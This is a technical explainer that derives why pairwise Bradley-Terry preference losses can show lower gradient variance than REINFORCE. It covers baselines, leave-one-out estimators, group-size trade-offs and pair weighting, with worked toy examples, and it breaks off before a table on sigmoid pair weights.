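# Why pairwise Bradley-Terry preference losses can have lower gradient variance than REINFORCE

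## How REINFORCE and the Bradley-Terry loss turn sampled solutions into gradients

REINFORCE and the Bradley-Terry preference loss are two ways to train a model that samples its answers, such as a network that plans delivery routes or a language model that writes text. REINFORCE weights each sampled answer by a numerical reward. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only which of two sampled answers is better, and raises that answer's probability relative to the other's. In *Preference-Driven Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Conditional Computation*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a routing system called POCCO both ways and measured gradient variance roughly 80 to 170,000 times lower under the preference loss. They attributed the reduction to the loss's "pairwise, centered signal".

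A gap that large could reflect a real reduction in noise, or it could come partly from the smaller scale of the preference loss, in which case that part would matter little. Telling these explanations apart requires writing both gradients in the same notation.

### A network that builds a tour

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest closed route through all the cities in a given set. A neural solver takes the cities' coordinates as input and builds the route one city at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every unvisited city and samples the next one from those probabilities. POCCO handles a harder version with several competing objectives, using a vector of weights to combine the separate tour lengths into one number. The single-objective version is enough for the explanation here.

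The *policy* is the probability distribution over complete tours that these step-by-step choices define. Write x for the problem instance, y for a tour and π(y | x) for the probability that the network builds y. That probability is a product over steps, so its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*, is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier steps)

The sum of log-probabilities grows in magnitude with problem size. If a network starts from a fixed city and picks each later city uniformly at random from those not yet visited, a 20-city tour has a log-likelihood of about −39, and a 100-city tour about −359.

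The same setup describes a language model writing an answer, with the prompt in place of the instance and tokens in place of cities. The log-likelihood of the answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations treat a whole completion as a single action, and this section treats a tour the same way. In both settings, the current state and the policy's choice fully determine the next state, so once the instance or prompt is fixed, the only randomness in the solution comes from the policy's sampling.

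The *score* of a solution is the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters:

s(y) = ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient of the log-likelihood of a solution y is a vector with one entry per parameter. Moving the parameters slightly in its direction makes y more likely. Like the log-likelihood, the gradient is a sum over the steps of y.

Scores have a property on which much of the later argument depends: over the policy's own samples they average to zero. Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so

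E[s(y)] = Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible tours. The first equality assumes that the tours come from the very policy whose score appears in the formula. That is *on-policy sampling*. If the tours come from an older copy of the network, another model or a stored dataset, the two sets of probabilities differ and the average need not vanish. The condition is stricter than it looks. Large language-model systems often generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and Lambert describes how small numerical differences between the two leave a nonzero average score even when both hold identical parameters.

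For example, suppose only two tours are possible, a short one of length 8 and a long one of length 10, and the network has a single parameter θ. It picks the short tour with probability σ(θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If that probability is currently 0.25, differentiating the two log-likelihoods gives a score of 0.75 for the short tour and −0.25 for the long one. Their probability-weighted average is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.

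### REINFORCE

The *reward* r(y) is the number that training tries to make large. For routing it is the tour length with a minus sign. The natural objective is the expected reward over the policy's samples, but its gradient presents a difficulty: the length of a given tour does not depend on the network's parameters at all. The parameters only change how often each tour comes up. The way round this is to differentiate the probabilities, using the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π:

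∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) r(y) s(y) = E[r(y) s(y)]

The right-hand side is an average over sampled tours, so a program can estimate it by drawing some tours and multiplying each one's reward by its score. And because scores average to zero, subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the expected gradient where it was. The constant is the *baseline*, and it gives REINFORCE its usual form:

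g = (r(y) − b) s(y)

The difference r(y) − b is the *advantage*. The update changes a tour's log-likelihood in proportion to its advantage, raising it if the tour beats the baseline and lowering it if the tour falls short. Because optimisation software minimises, programmers usually enter the loss −(r(y) − b) log π(y | x), hold the advantage fixed, and let automatic differentiation compute −g.

Williams introduced REINFORCE. In Lambert's account of Williams's paper, the update is the product of a learning rate, an "offset reinforcement" (r − b), and a "characteristic eligibility" (the score).

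The formula allows different choices of the baseline b, and routing researchers have used more than one. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two. The Attention Model, an early solver, takes its baseline from a previous version of itself. POMO, a later solver, samples many tours for the same instance and subtracts their mean reward. Both methods judge a tour's length against what the network usually achieves, which already centres the signal to some degree. So when Fan and colleagues contrast "absolute" returns with a centred pairwise signal, the REINFORCE formula they use for comparison also has a baseline.

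In the toy case the rewards are −8 and −10, and their mean under the policy is −9.5. With that mean as the baseline, the short tour has an advantage of 1.5 and the long one −0.5. The gradient estimate is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 when the short tour is sampled and −0.5 × −0.25 = 0.125 when the long one is. Both are positive, so either sample moves θ towards the short tour, but the first estimate is nine times as large. Their average under the policy, 0.375, is the true gradient of the expected reward.

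### From comparisons to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of contests and comparisons. In its original form each item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). It is more convenient to measure strength on a logarithmic scale. With pᵢ = exp(uᵢ), the same probability becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

From here on, "strength" means u. Only differences in strength matter, since a constant added to every u cancels out. Fitting strengths to a record of results means minimising −log σ(u of the winner − u of the loser), summed over the comparisons. Language-model developers commonly use this method to train a reward model, a separate network whose output for a piece of text serves as u. Its training data are choices between pairs of texts.

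The preference loss examined here has no separate network. It puts the policy's own log-likelihood where the strength would go. Let w be the better of two sampled solutions and l the worse. The *margin* is

m = log π(w | x) − log π(l | x)

and the *pairwise loss* is

L = −log σ(β m)

The positive constant β, called the *temperature*, scales the margin m inside the sigmoid. The loss can also be written as log(1 + exp(−βm)), which is close to zero when the margin strongly favours the winner, about 0.69 when the margin is zero, and nearly linear in the margin when it strongly favours the loser.

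When β = 1, σ(m) equals π(w | x) / (π(w | x) + π(l | x)), so each solution's probability is its strength in the original Bradley-Terry model. In the toy case, a pair with one short and one long tour gives σ(m) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25 and a loss of about 1.39. If training raised the probability of the short tour to 0.75, the loss on the same pair would fall to 0.29.

But why should a log-likelihood stand in for quality at all? Pan and colleagues answer with a derivation that starts from a modified objective: expected reward plus β times the entropy of the policy, where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over tours. (They write α for this constant.) The policy that maximises this objective has a known form,

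π*(y | x) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

in which Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real instance, since it is a sum over every possible tour. Solving for the reward, however, gives r(y) = β log π*(y | x) + β log Z(x), and the second term is the same for every tour of the instance. It cancels when one tour's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains is β times a difference of log-likelihoods, which goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula.

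This is a good reason to try the loss, but it doesn't show what policy training will produce, because the identity holds for the optimal policy and the loss applies it to a network that is still learning. The labels also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the weaker item some chance of winning, whereas the shorter tour always wins a comparison of tour lengths.

The comparison also discards the size of the difference in reward, which Pan and colleagues consider a benefit. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change which tour in a pair is better. If the log-likelihoods are the same, a pair with lengths 8 and 10 produces the same loss as a pair with lengths 8 and 80, while REINFORCE would produce much larger advantages for the second pair. Pan and colleagues were worried that as a solver improves, its tours become nearly equal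 in length, which shrinks the advantages and therefore the REINFORCE updates.

### Variants of the margin

Fan and colleagues divide each log-likelihood by the number of steps in its solution before taking the difference, so their margin compares average log-likelihoods per step. This *length normalisation* keeps a long solution from looking unlikely merely because it has more steps. SimPO, a preference method for language models, does the same with tokens. In the travelling-salesman problem, every tour of an instance visits the same cities, so there is no such bias to remove, and dividing by the number of steps has the same effect on the loss as using a smaller β. Fan and colleagues chose temperatures of 3.5 for two objectives and 4.5 for three, which apply to these per-step averages.

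Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the best-known pairwise loss for language models. It adds a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and measures each log-likelihood relative to that copy:

L = −log σ( β [ log π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x) − log π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x) ] )

The loss therefore falls when the model has shifted more towards the winner than towards the loser, relative to the reference. The derivation follows the same steps as for the routing loss, except that a penalty for drifting from the reference replaces the entropy bonus. The routing loss is the special case in which the reference gives every solution equal probability, so the two reference terms cancel.

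The bigger practical difference is often where the pairs come from. Standard DPO trains on stored pairs, many of them written by other models, while Fan's and Pan's routing solvers sample new tours from the current policy at each training step and compare all of them with one another. Lambert also describes online versions of DPO that sample from the current model. The score averages to zero over samples from the current policy, but generally not over stored pairs.

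### Gradient variance and the noise-to-signal ratio

Each draw of tours gives a different gradient. Write g for a sampled gradient under either loss and E[g] for its mean. The *gradient variance* is the expected squared distance between the two:

V = E‖g − E[g]‖²

The *noise-to-signal ratio* divides this by the squared length of the mean gradient:

V / ‖E[g]‖²

In the toy case, the REINFORCE gradient is 1.125 a quarter of the time and 0.125 otherwise, so its mean is 0.375. Its variance is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The noise-to-signal ratio, the variance divided by the squared mean, is 0.1875 / 0.375², or about 1.33, so the standard deviation of a single draw is slightly larger than the mean.

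Now multiply the loss by a constant c. Every sampled gradient becomes cg, the mean becomes cE[g], and

E‖cg − cE[g]‖² = c² E‖g − E[g]‖²

Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies both the variance and the squared length of the mean gradient by c², so their ratio stays the same. Recording the toy tours in units ten times smaller, as lengths 80 and 100, raises the REINFORCE variance from 0.1875 to 18.75 but leaves the ratio at 1.33. The learning problem has not changed, and with plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by ten would reproduce the original updates exactly.

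Averaging over more samples reduces noise in a way that changing the learning rate cannot. The mean of twelve independent gradients has the same expected value as a single gradient but one twelfth of the variance, so the ratio also falls, here to about 0.11. A fair comparison must therefore give both losses the same number of sampled tours, since a single pairwise gradient already uses two.

Raw variances from the two losses are hard to compare because the gradients are scaled differently. The REINFORCE gradient scales with the units of the reward, while the pairwise gradient scales with β and, in POCCO, is divided by the number of steps. Fan and colleagues published variances without the mean gradients needed to normalize them, so readers cannot tell from those figures alone whether a gradient is less noisy or just smaller.

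## Where REINFORCE's variance comes from and what centring removes

A REINFORCE gradient can be noisy for reasons unrelated to which tours are good. Subtracting a sensible baseline from the rewards removes part of this noise, but no baseline removes all of it. Only noise reduction beyond what an ordinary baseline achieves counts as an advantage of a pairwise loss.

### A constant in the reward

For example, a network with one parameter might choose between two actions, each with probability ½. The first action has a reward of 11 and a score of +½. The second has a reward of 10 and a score of −½. The true gradient of the expected reward is ½ × 11 × ½ − ½ × 10 × ½ = 0.25, so training should gradually favour the first action.

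With one sample and no baseline, the REINFORCE estimate is either 11 × ½ = 5.5 or 10 × (−½) = −5. Both are at least twenty times the size of the true gradient, 0.25, and the second has the wrong sign. The variance is 5.25², or about 27.6, and the noise-to-signal ratio is 441. With a baseline of 10.5, the estimate is ½ × ½ = 0.25 for the first action and (−½) × (−½) = 0.25 for the second, so the variance is zero.

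The difference between the two rewards is the same in both calculations. The noise came from the ten or so units of reward that the network receives whichever action it picks. Without a baseline, that constant adds an update that raises the probability of whichever action was sampled. These updates cancel over many samples because the scores average to zero, but they don't cancel within a single sample.

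For a fixed instance, the variance of a one-sample gradient with baseline b is

V(b) = E[(r − b)² ‖s‖²] − ‖E[g]‖²

The second term does not depend on b, since E[b s] = b E[s] = 0. The baseline may differ from one instance to the next. It may even be random, as long as it is independent of the sample whose score it multiplies. If the size of the score is also independent of the reward, the formula splits into recognisable parts:

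V(b) = E‖s‖² × [Var(r) + (r̄ − b)²] − ‖E[g]‖²

Here r̄ is the policy's mean reward on the instance. In the two-action example, E‖s‖² and Var(r) are both 0.25, while the squared offset without a baseline is 10.5² = 110.25. Centring removes the offset but does not change the spread of the rewards or the size of the score.

### Instances, solution length and the spread of rewards

Instances differ in their mean reward, so using one baseline for a whole batch leaves an offset in the advantages for most of them. Suppose the reward is negative tour length, and the policy's tours average 4 units on one instance and 8 on another. A shared baseline of −6 gives almost every tour of the first instance a positive advantage and almost every tour of the second a negative one, whatever their quality. The same problem occurs in language models with easy and hard prompts. A separate baseline for each instance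 removes the offset.

Instances may also differ in their expected gradients, and no baseline removes the variance this causes. Even with unlimited samples per instance, the gradient depends on which instances are in the batch. Only a larger number of instances averages this out.

Solution length enters through the score, which is a sum over steps. On-policy, each step's score averages to zero given the steps before it, so the cross terms vanish and E‖s‖² is the sum of the steps' own expected squared sizes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare this growth to a random walk. They approximate the size of a step's score by looking only at its gradient with respect to the logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. For a step that picks option yₜ, the squared size is

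1 − 2π(yₜ) + Σ π(v)²

where the sum runs over all the options at that step. It is close to zero when the model was nearly certain of its choice. For an untrained solver with k equally likely cities left, it equals 1 − 1/k. Adding this up over a tour gives about 15.5 for 20 cities and 93.8 for 100, so the longer tour's squared score is about six times as large. The reward arrives only when the tour is complete, which means the same number multiplies every step's score, including the scores of steps that had little to do with the result.

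The spread of rewards within an instance contributes both signal and noise. If every tour of an instance had the same length, there would be nothing to learn from it. Doubling all the reward differences doubles a centred gradient but leaves its noise-to-signal ratio unchanged. The spread is noisy because a single good result raises the probability of every choice in the tour, including the bad ones, so it takes many samples to tell which choices are good.

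Averaging over K independent samples divides the within-instance variance by K. A solver that estimates its baseline from only a few sampled tours will get the baseline slightly wrong.

### The baseline with the lowest variance

When score size and reward are related, the mean reward is generally not the best baseline. Setting the derivative of V(b) to zero gives

b* = E[r ‖s‖²] / E‖s‖²

The baseline b* that minimises the variance is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared norm of each solution's score s. Any other baseline b adds (b − b*)² E‖s‖² to the variance.

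In the earlier two-tour case, with lengths 8 and 10, REINFORCE had a variance of 0.1875 when its baseline was the mean reward of −9.5. The formula for b* gives a baseline of −8.5. The short tour then contributes 0.5 × 0.75 and the long one −1.5 × (−0.25). Both products are 0.375, so the variance is zero. The best baseline is closer to the short tour's reward because the short tour is rarer and has the larger score.

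With one parameter and two outcomes, some baseline always removes all the variance. Real policies have many parameters and many possible outcomes, so a single baseline value can't make every sampled gradient equal.

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) traces the formula from Dayan's work in 1991 through later derivations by Greensmith and colleagues and by Weaver and Tao. It also notes that the formula reduces to the group's mean reward when all the scores in a group are about the same size. Computing it exactly for a large model takes a lot of compute because each sample needs a separate gradient. Recent work on language models has mostly looked for substitutes that need less compute.

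Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) assume in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* that the squared score is proportional to the number of tokens, so their baseline is a length-weighted mean reward. If a correct answer has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one has 3,000, the plain mean of the 0/1 rewards is 0.5 and the weighted mean is 0.25. In the travelling-salesman problem, every tour of an instance has the same number of steps, so the two means are equal.

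Hao and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on mathematics problems, using fresh samples for every update with both. Their method's average single-attempt accuracy was 0.16 points higher than GRPO's on MATH-500 and 0.54 points higher on AIME 2024, but 0.21 points lower on AIME 2025. The differences are small, and the methods differed in more than their baselines, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.

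Li, Xu and colleagues give each token position its own baseline. At position t, the baseline weights each sample's reward by the size of the score accumulated up to that point, estimated with the logit approximation. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, training with other baselines went well for hundreds of steps, then collapsed as the size of the gradient surged. Their method stayed stable, and with groups of 4 samples it matched the performance of groups of 32 while using over 65% fewer tokens. This is much stronger evidence for using a baseline other than the plain mean, although it comes from long reasoning problems, where the samples' scores can diverge over many steps.

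Li, Lan and Qi (2026) make a third correction in *When Right Meets Wrong*. They start with the mean reward and add twice the covariance between the reward and how far the model has raised an answer's log-likelihood above a reference. They report 25–35% lower gradient variance. But they also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the scale of the gradient, so it's hard to tell from the percentage alone how much noise they removed.

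*Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing estimators on normalised noise. A score-weighted baseline had the lowest normalised noise of those tested, and at a fixed learning rate it also gave the best accuracy on all four benchmarks. Its normalised noise was still about 13,400, so a good baseline can remove a great deal of variance and leave a gradient that is mostly noise.

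### Other samples as the baseline

A solver does not know its true mean reward on an instance, but it can estimate it by sampling several tours. The leave-one-out baseline for a tour is the mean reward of the other tours in the group. For K samples, the gradient is

ĝ = (1/K) Σᵢ sᵢ (rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ)

where r̄₋ᵢ is the mean reward of all samples except i. Leaving out the sample's own reward keeps the baseline independent of its score. For two different samples, E[sᵢ rⱼ] = E[sᵢ] E[rⱼ] = 0, so the mean gradient is exactly right for any K of at least 2.

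Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, introduced this form of REINFORCE for models that build a structured answer and tested it on the travelling-salesman problem. They pointed out that drawing several tours for the same instance also saves computation, because the part of the network that encodes the map needs to run only once. In a later paper, they credit the idea of forming each sample's baseline from the other samples to VIMCO, Mnih and Rezende's 2016 method for training models with hidden variables. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought the estimator to language-model training from human preferences under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO.

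In the two-action example, two samples are equally likely to be the same action or different actions. Each sample's baseline is the other's reward. If the actions are the same, their rewards are equal and the gradient is zero. If they differ, the gradient is ½ × (1 × ½ + (−1) × (−½)) = 0.5. The mean is therefore 0.25 and the variance 0.0625.

| Estimator | Samples | Mean gradient | Variance | Noise-to-signal ratio |
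|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1 | 0.25 | 27.6 | 441 |
| Baseline of 10.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| No baseline | 2 | 0.25 | 13.8 | 220.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Group mean, own reward included | 2 | 0.125 | 0.0156 | 1 |

For the same two samples, the leave-one-out baseline lowers the variance by a factor of 220. The variance in the last row is another four times lower, but only because including a sample's own reward in the mean multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K, which is ½ here. Doubling the learning rate would undo this scaling.

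Centring also has effects this large outside toy examples. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) compares several estimators on a trained image model that compresses each picture into 20 codes, each with 10 possible values. With four samples, the log gradient variance was 13.81 for REINFORCE without a baseline and 7.06 with the leave-one-out baseline, which leaves the estimator's mean unchanged. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline reduced the variance by a factor of about 850.

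A factor of 850 is well inside the range that Fan and colleagues reported between REINFORCE and their preference loss. Their REINFORCE formula already subtracts a baseline, so centring, to which they partly attribute the gap, could explain it only if that baseline was a poor fit.

### A group baseline is already a pairwise comparison

Leave-one-out REINFORCE doesn't look like a comparison between pairs, but a short rearrangement turns it into one. Write the baseline out in full, and note that the average of (rᵢ − rⱼ) over the other samples j is the same as rᵢ minus their average:

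ĝ = 1/(K(K − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ sᵢ (rᵢ − rⱼ)

Every pair of samples appears twice in this double sum, once in each order. The two appearances add up to

sᵢ (rᵢ − rⱼ) + sⱼ (rⱼ − rᵢ) = (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)

and therefore

ĝ = 1/(K(K − 1)) Σᵢ<ⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)

This is exact for any rewards, any policy and any K of at least 2. For each pair, the update raises the log-likelihood of the better solution and lowers that of the worse one with equal weight. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the differences between them. Using the mean of the whole group as the baseline only scales the update by (K − 1)/K. POMO uses such a baseline, so its update is also built from pairwise comparisons.

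With 0/1 rewards, a pair contributes only if one answer is right and the other wrong. In a group of eight with three correct answers, 15 of the 28 pairs contribute. Li, Lan and Qi derive the corresponding result for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The objective becomes that standard deviation times the difference between the average probability ratio of the correct answers and that of the incorrect ones. An answer's probability ratio is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Within a group, all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer have equal weight.

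REINFORCE with a group baseline is therefore as pairwise and centred as a Bradley-Terry loss. Both gradients use the same difference of scores, sᵢ − sⱼ, but weight it differently. REINFORCE weights it by the reward difference. Any advantage of the preference loss over a properly centred REINFORCE has to come from its choice of pair weight or from a change in scale.

The pairwise form also explains the remaining noise in the two-action example, where half of all pairs are identical and so contribute nothing. Kool and colleagues designed an estimator that never draws the same solution twice and uses weights to correct for the change in sampling. On 20-city tours, it trained better than leave-one-out REINFORCE with the same total number of samples. On the image model, which has so many possible codes that duplicates are rare, its log-variance was 7.05, against 7.06 for leave-one-out REINFORCE.

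### How close the group mean comes to the true mean

An average over all pairs in a sample has been known as a U-statistic since Hoeffding's work in 1948. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of U-statistics to GRPO. Its main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the reuse of samples over several updates and the penalty for drifting from a reference model, so it is an analysis of leave-one-out REINFORCE. A supplement covers the omitted parts separately.

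Their comparison is with an "oracle" estimator that has the true mean reward r̄ as its baseline. Let dᵢ = rᵢ − r̄ be a sample's deviation from that mean. Since rᵢ − rⱼ = dᵢ − dⱼ, each pair's contribution expands into

(dᵢ − dⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) = dᵢsᵢ + dⱼsⱼ − dᵢsⱼ − dⱼsᵢ

and summing over pairs gives

ĝ = (1/K) Σᵢ dᵢsᵢ − 1/(K(K − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ dᵢsⱼ

The first sum is the oracle estimator. The second consists of products of one sample's reward deviation and another sample's score. These products average to zero and carry no information about which solutions are good. They are noise that comes from estimating the baseline from the same small group.

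Hoeffding's decomposition separates the estimator into its mean, the oracle's fluctuation around that mean, and the mismatched products. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The oracle part shrinks like 1/K and the mismatched part like 1/K², so the mismatched part becomes negligible for large groups. As the group grows, GRPO's mean squared error therefore approaches what it would be if the true mean reward were known, which Zhou and colleagues call the oracle property.

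They also prove that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt can do better. This result assumes that the squared size of the score is uncorrelated with the reward on each prompt, which is exactly the condition under which b* equals the mean. The two-tour example violates this condition. Li, Xu and colleagues show that score size differs widely between answers in the same group, but how far b* lies from the mean depends on how those differences relate to reward. The oracle property does not need the condition, so the group mean approaches the true mean as a baseline whether or not the true mean is the best choice.

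To test the theory, Zhou and colleagues wrote 500 arithmetic problems and measured gradient errors for three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: the base model, an instruction-tuned one, and the instruction-tuned one with worked examples in its prompt. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE without a baseline had the largest error at every group size from 4 to 64. The leave-one-out version was close to the oracle with groups of 8 and nearly indistinguishable from it with groups of 32 or 64. The errors also fell as the model became more accurate and its answers less random.

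### Choosing the group size

Larger groups give better baselines, but for a fixed number of samples they leave room for fewer prompts. A follow-up paper works out this trade-off exactly. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, show that with B prompts and K samples for each, the gradient's mean squared error is

c₁/B + c₂/(BK) + c₃/(BK(K − 1))

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts. The oracle's noise within a prompt is c₂, and c₃ sets the size of the mismatched products:

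c₃ = E[E‖s‖² × Var(r)] + E‖g(x)‖²

The inner average and the variance are over answers to one prompt, the outer averages are over prompts, and g(x) is the true gradient for prompt x.

In the two-action example, c₁ is zero because there is only one instance, c₂ is zero because the oracle has no noise, and c₃ is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25² = 0.125. The formula gives a variance of 0.0625 with two samples, matching the table, and about 0.0104 with four. Splitting those four samples into two separate pairs and averaging the two gradients would give 0.03125, three times the variance from comparing every sample with every other.

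Gong and colleagues estimated the constants for five reasoning datasets partway through training, using only the parameters in the last four of the model's 28 blocks. The ratio c₃/c₂ was between 0.91 and 1.01 for all five. At that ratio, a group of 2 has nearly double the oracle's within-prompt variance, a group of 8 has about 13% more, and a group of 32 has about 3% more. This fits the earlier measurements on arithmetic problems. A method that draws a single pair per prompt is therefore at a real disadvantage, unless its pair weight compensates.

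The differences between prompts turned out to be small by comparison. The ratio c₃/c₁ ranged from 7 on a number-base conversion task to 291 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and 507 on the competition problems of DAPO-Math-17k. For a fixed total number of samples, the error is lowest at

K = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

which comes to about 4 for base conversion, 18 for GSM8K and 24 for DAPO-Math-17k.

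The error is quite flat around the optimal group size, though. With the GSM8K ratios, the formula gives an error only 4% above the minimum for groups of 8 and about 2% above it for groups of 32. The error rises more sharply for very small groups, to 19% above the minimum for groups of 4 and 73% for groups of 2. This flatness may explain why training results only roughly identify the best size. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 samples per update, groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint but the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On the harder MATH dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter model and one run per setting, the best size was 64 or 128, and accuracy ranged only from 74.9% to 78.2%.

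The best size also changes during training, so Gong and colleagues re-estimate it from a separate pilot sample about every 50 updates. Because c₁ is small, an unbiased estimate of it can easily be zero or negative, and because c₁ is in the denominator, such an estimate would call for an absurdly large group. Their method therefore adds a penalty for uncertainty to the estimated error of each candidate size. When c₁ is poorly known, this penalty applies mostly to large groups.

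This adaptive choice added 7–10% to training time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it on DAPO problems averaged 45.1% accuracy over ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for the best fixed group size, 64, and 40.8% for groups of 4. Accuracy did not rise steadily with fixed group size, since groups of 16 scored 44.2% and groups of 32 scored 41.4%. The error formula has no such dip, so the differences between runs probably include a few points of chance, and the adaptive method's lead over the best fixed size is well within that.

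## What the sign and the sigmoid do to the gradient

REINFORCE with a group baseline already compares solutions in pairs, so a Bradley-Terry loss can differ from it only in how it weights each pair. The loss replaces the reward difference with its sign and multiplies that sign by a sigmoid factor, which shrinks as the model comes to favour the better solution. A training method can make either change without the other, and the two changes affect the variance differently.

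### Deriving the pair weight

The pairwise loss is L = −log σ(βm), where m is the margin. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z). The chain rule then gives

∇L = −β σ(−βm) ∇m

The margin is one log-likelihood minus another, so its gradient is the difference of two scores, s_w − s_l. Gradient descent moves the parameters against ∇L, and the pair therefore contributes the update

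β σ(−βm) (s_w − s_l)

In leave-one-out REINFORCE, the same pair contributes (r_w − r_l)(s_w − s_l), times a constant that depends only on the number of samples. For a single pair, both updates point in the same direction. If i and j are two solutions in either order, the weights on sᵢ − sⱼ are

REINFORCE: rᵢ − rⱼ

Bradley-Terry: sign(rᵢ − rⱼ) × β σ(−βm)

In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared the pairwise policy gradient with the gradient of DPO and also observed that the two have similar directions but different weights.

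Length normalisation divides each solution's log-likelihood by its number of steps T. This divides the scores too, so the update becomes β σ(−βm)(s_w/T_w − s_l/T_l). When both solutions have the same number of steps, only the weight shrinks, to at most β/T. With the temperature of 3.5 that Fan and colleagues used for two objectives, the weight for a 100-step tour can't exceed 0.035. When the lengths differ, as they can in vehicle routing, the shorter solution's score counts for more and the direction is no longer exactly s_w − s_l.

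Pan and colleagues compare every sampled tour with every other. When the gradient terms are grouped by tour, each tour's weight is the sum of the sigmoid factors for the tours it beats, minus the sum for the tours that beat it. Each pair adds an amount to one tour's weight and subtracts the same amount from the other's, so the weights in a group always sum to zero. This centres the loss without an explicit baseline.

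### What the sign discards

Suppose a solver samples five tours of one instance, four about equally good and one terrible. REINFORCE weights the gradient of each tour's log-probability by the tour's reward minus the group mean. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If only the sign of each comparison counts, a tour's weight is the number of pairs it wins minus the number it loses.

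| Reward | Reward minus mean | Also divided by standard deviation | Pairs won minus pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 19.2 | 0.54 | 4 |
| −11 | 18.2 | 0.51 | 2 |
| −12 | 17.2 | 0.49 | 0 |
| −13 | 16.2 | 0.46 | −2 |
| −100 | −70.8 | −2.00 | −4 |

The bad tour lowers the mean so much that REINFORCE raises the probability of all four other tours by nearly the same amount. The weights barely reflect the difference between rewards of −10 and −13, which a reasonably good solver still has to learn. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units but doesn't change the weights' proportions. Counting wins separates the four good tours by rank and gives the tour of length 13 a negative weight.

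The outlier also dominates the size of the update. If the five scores have similar norms and are nearly perpendicular, the squared norm of the group's gradient is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The worst tour accounts for 80% of that sum under REINFORCE and 40% when only wins and losses count. If that tour's length had been 14 instead of 100, the centred rewards would have been 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which are half the win-loss counts. So the sign gives weights proportional to those REINFORCE would produce if the rewards were evenly spaced.

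Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards, including a shift or a change of units, leaves the comparisons unchanged. Shifts also leave the reward gap itself unchanged, even without taking its sign. Wu, Zhu and colleagues built their method on that gap because of a weakness in PPO, a relative of REINFORCE that trains a second network to predict the baseline. If all the rewards for a prompt rise by a constant, the second network's predictions are wrong by that constant, and PPO makes different updates until the network adjusts. Using the gap between two samples avoids this problem, but the update still grows with the reward's units unless only the sign of the gap is kept.

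Because the sign discards the size of the gap, a tour that wins by 0.001 counts as much as one that wins by 10. When a program computes the tour lengths exactly, even the tiny win is real. Late in training, Pan and colleagues pair a sampled tour with a slightly improved version of it, found by local search. The improved tour is often only slightly shorter, so REINFORCE would give the improvement little weight, while a loss based on signs counts it in full. The equal weighting is a drawback when the comparison comes from a person or a learned reward model, because the choice of winner in a near-tie may then be little better than a coin flip. REINFORCE would give such a pair almost no weight.

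When rewards are 0 or 1, taking the sign of the reward gap has no effect, because every nonzero gap already has size 1. Most reasoning problems with checkable answers use these rewards, so of the two, only the sigmoid changes the gradient there.

### What the sigmoid does

The factor σ(−βm) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model currently assigns to the wrong outcome. At β = 1, it equals the loser's share of the two solutions' combined probability. The table gives the full pair weight, β σ(−βm), at two temperatures. The smaller, 0.05, is the value Pan and colleagues list for 100-city travelling-salesman problems.

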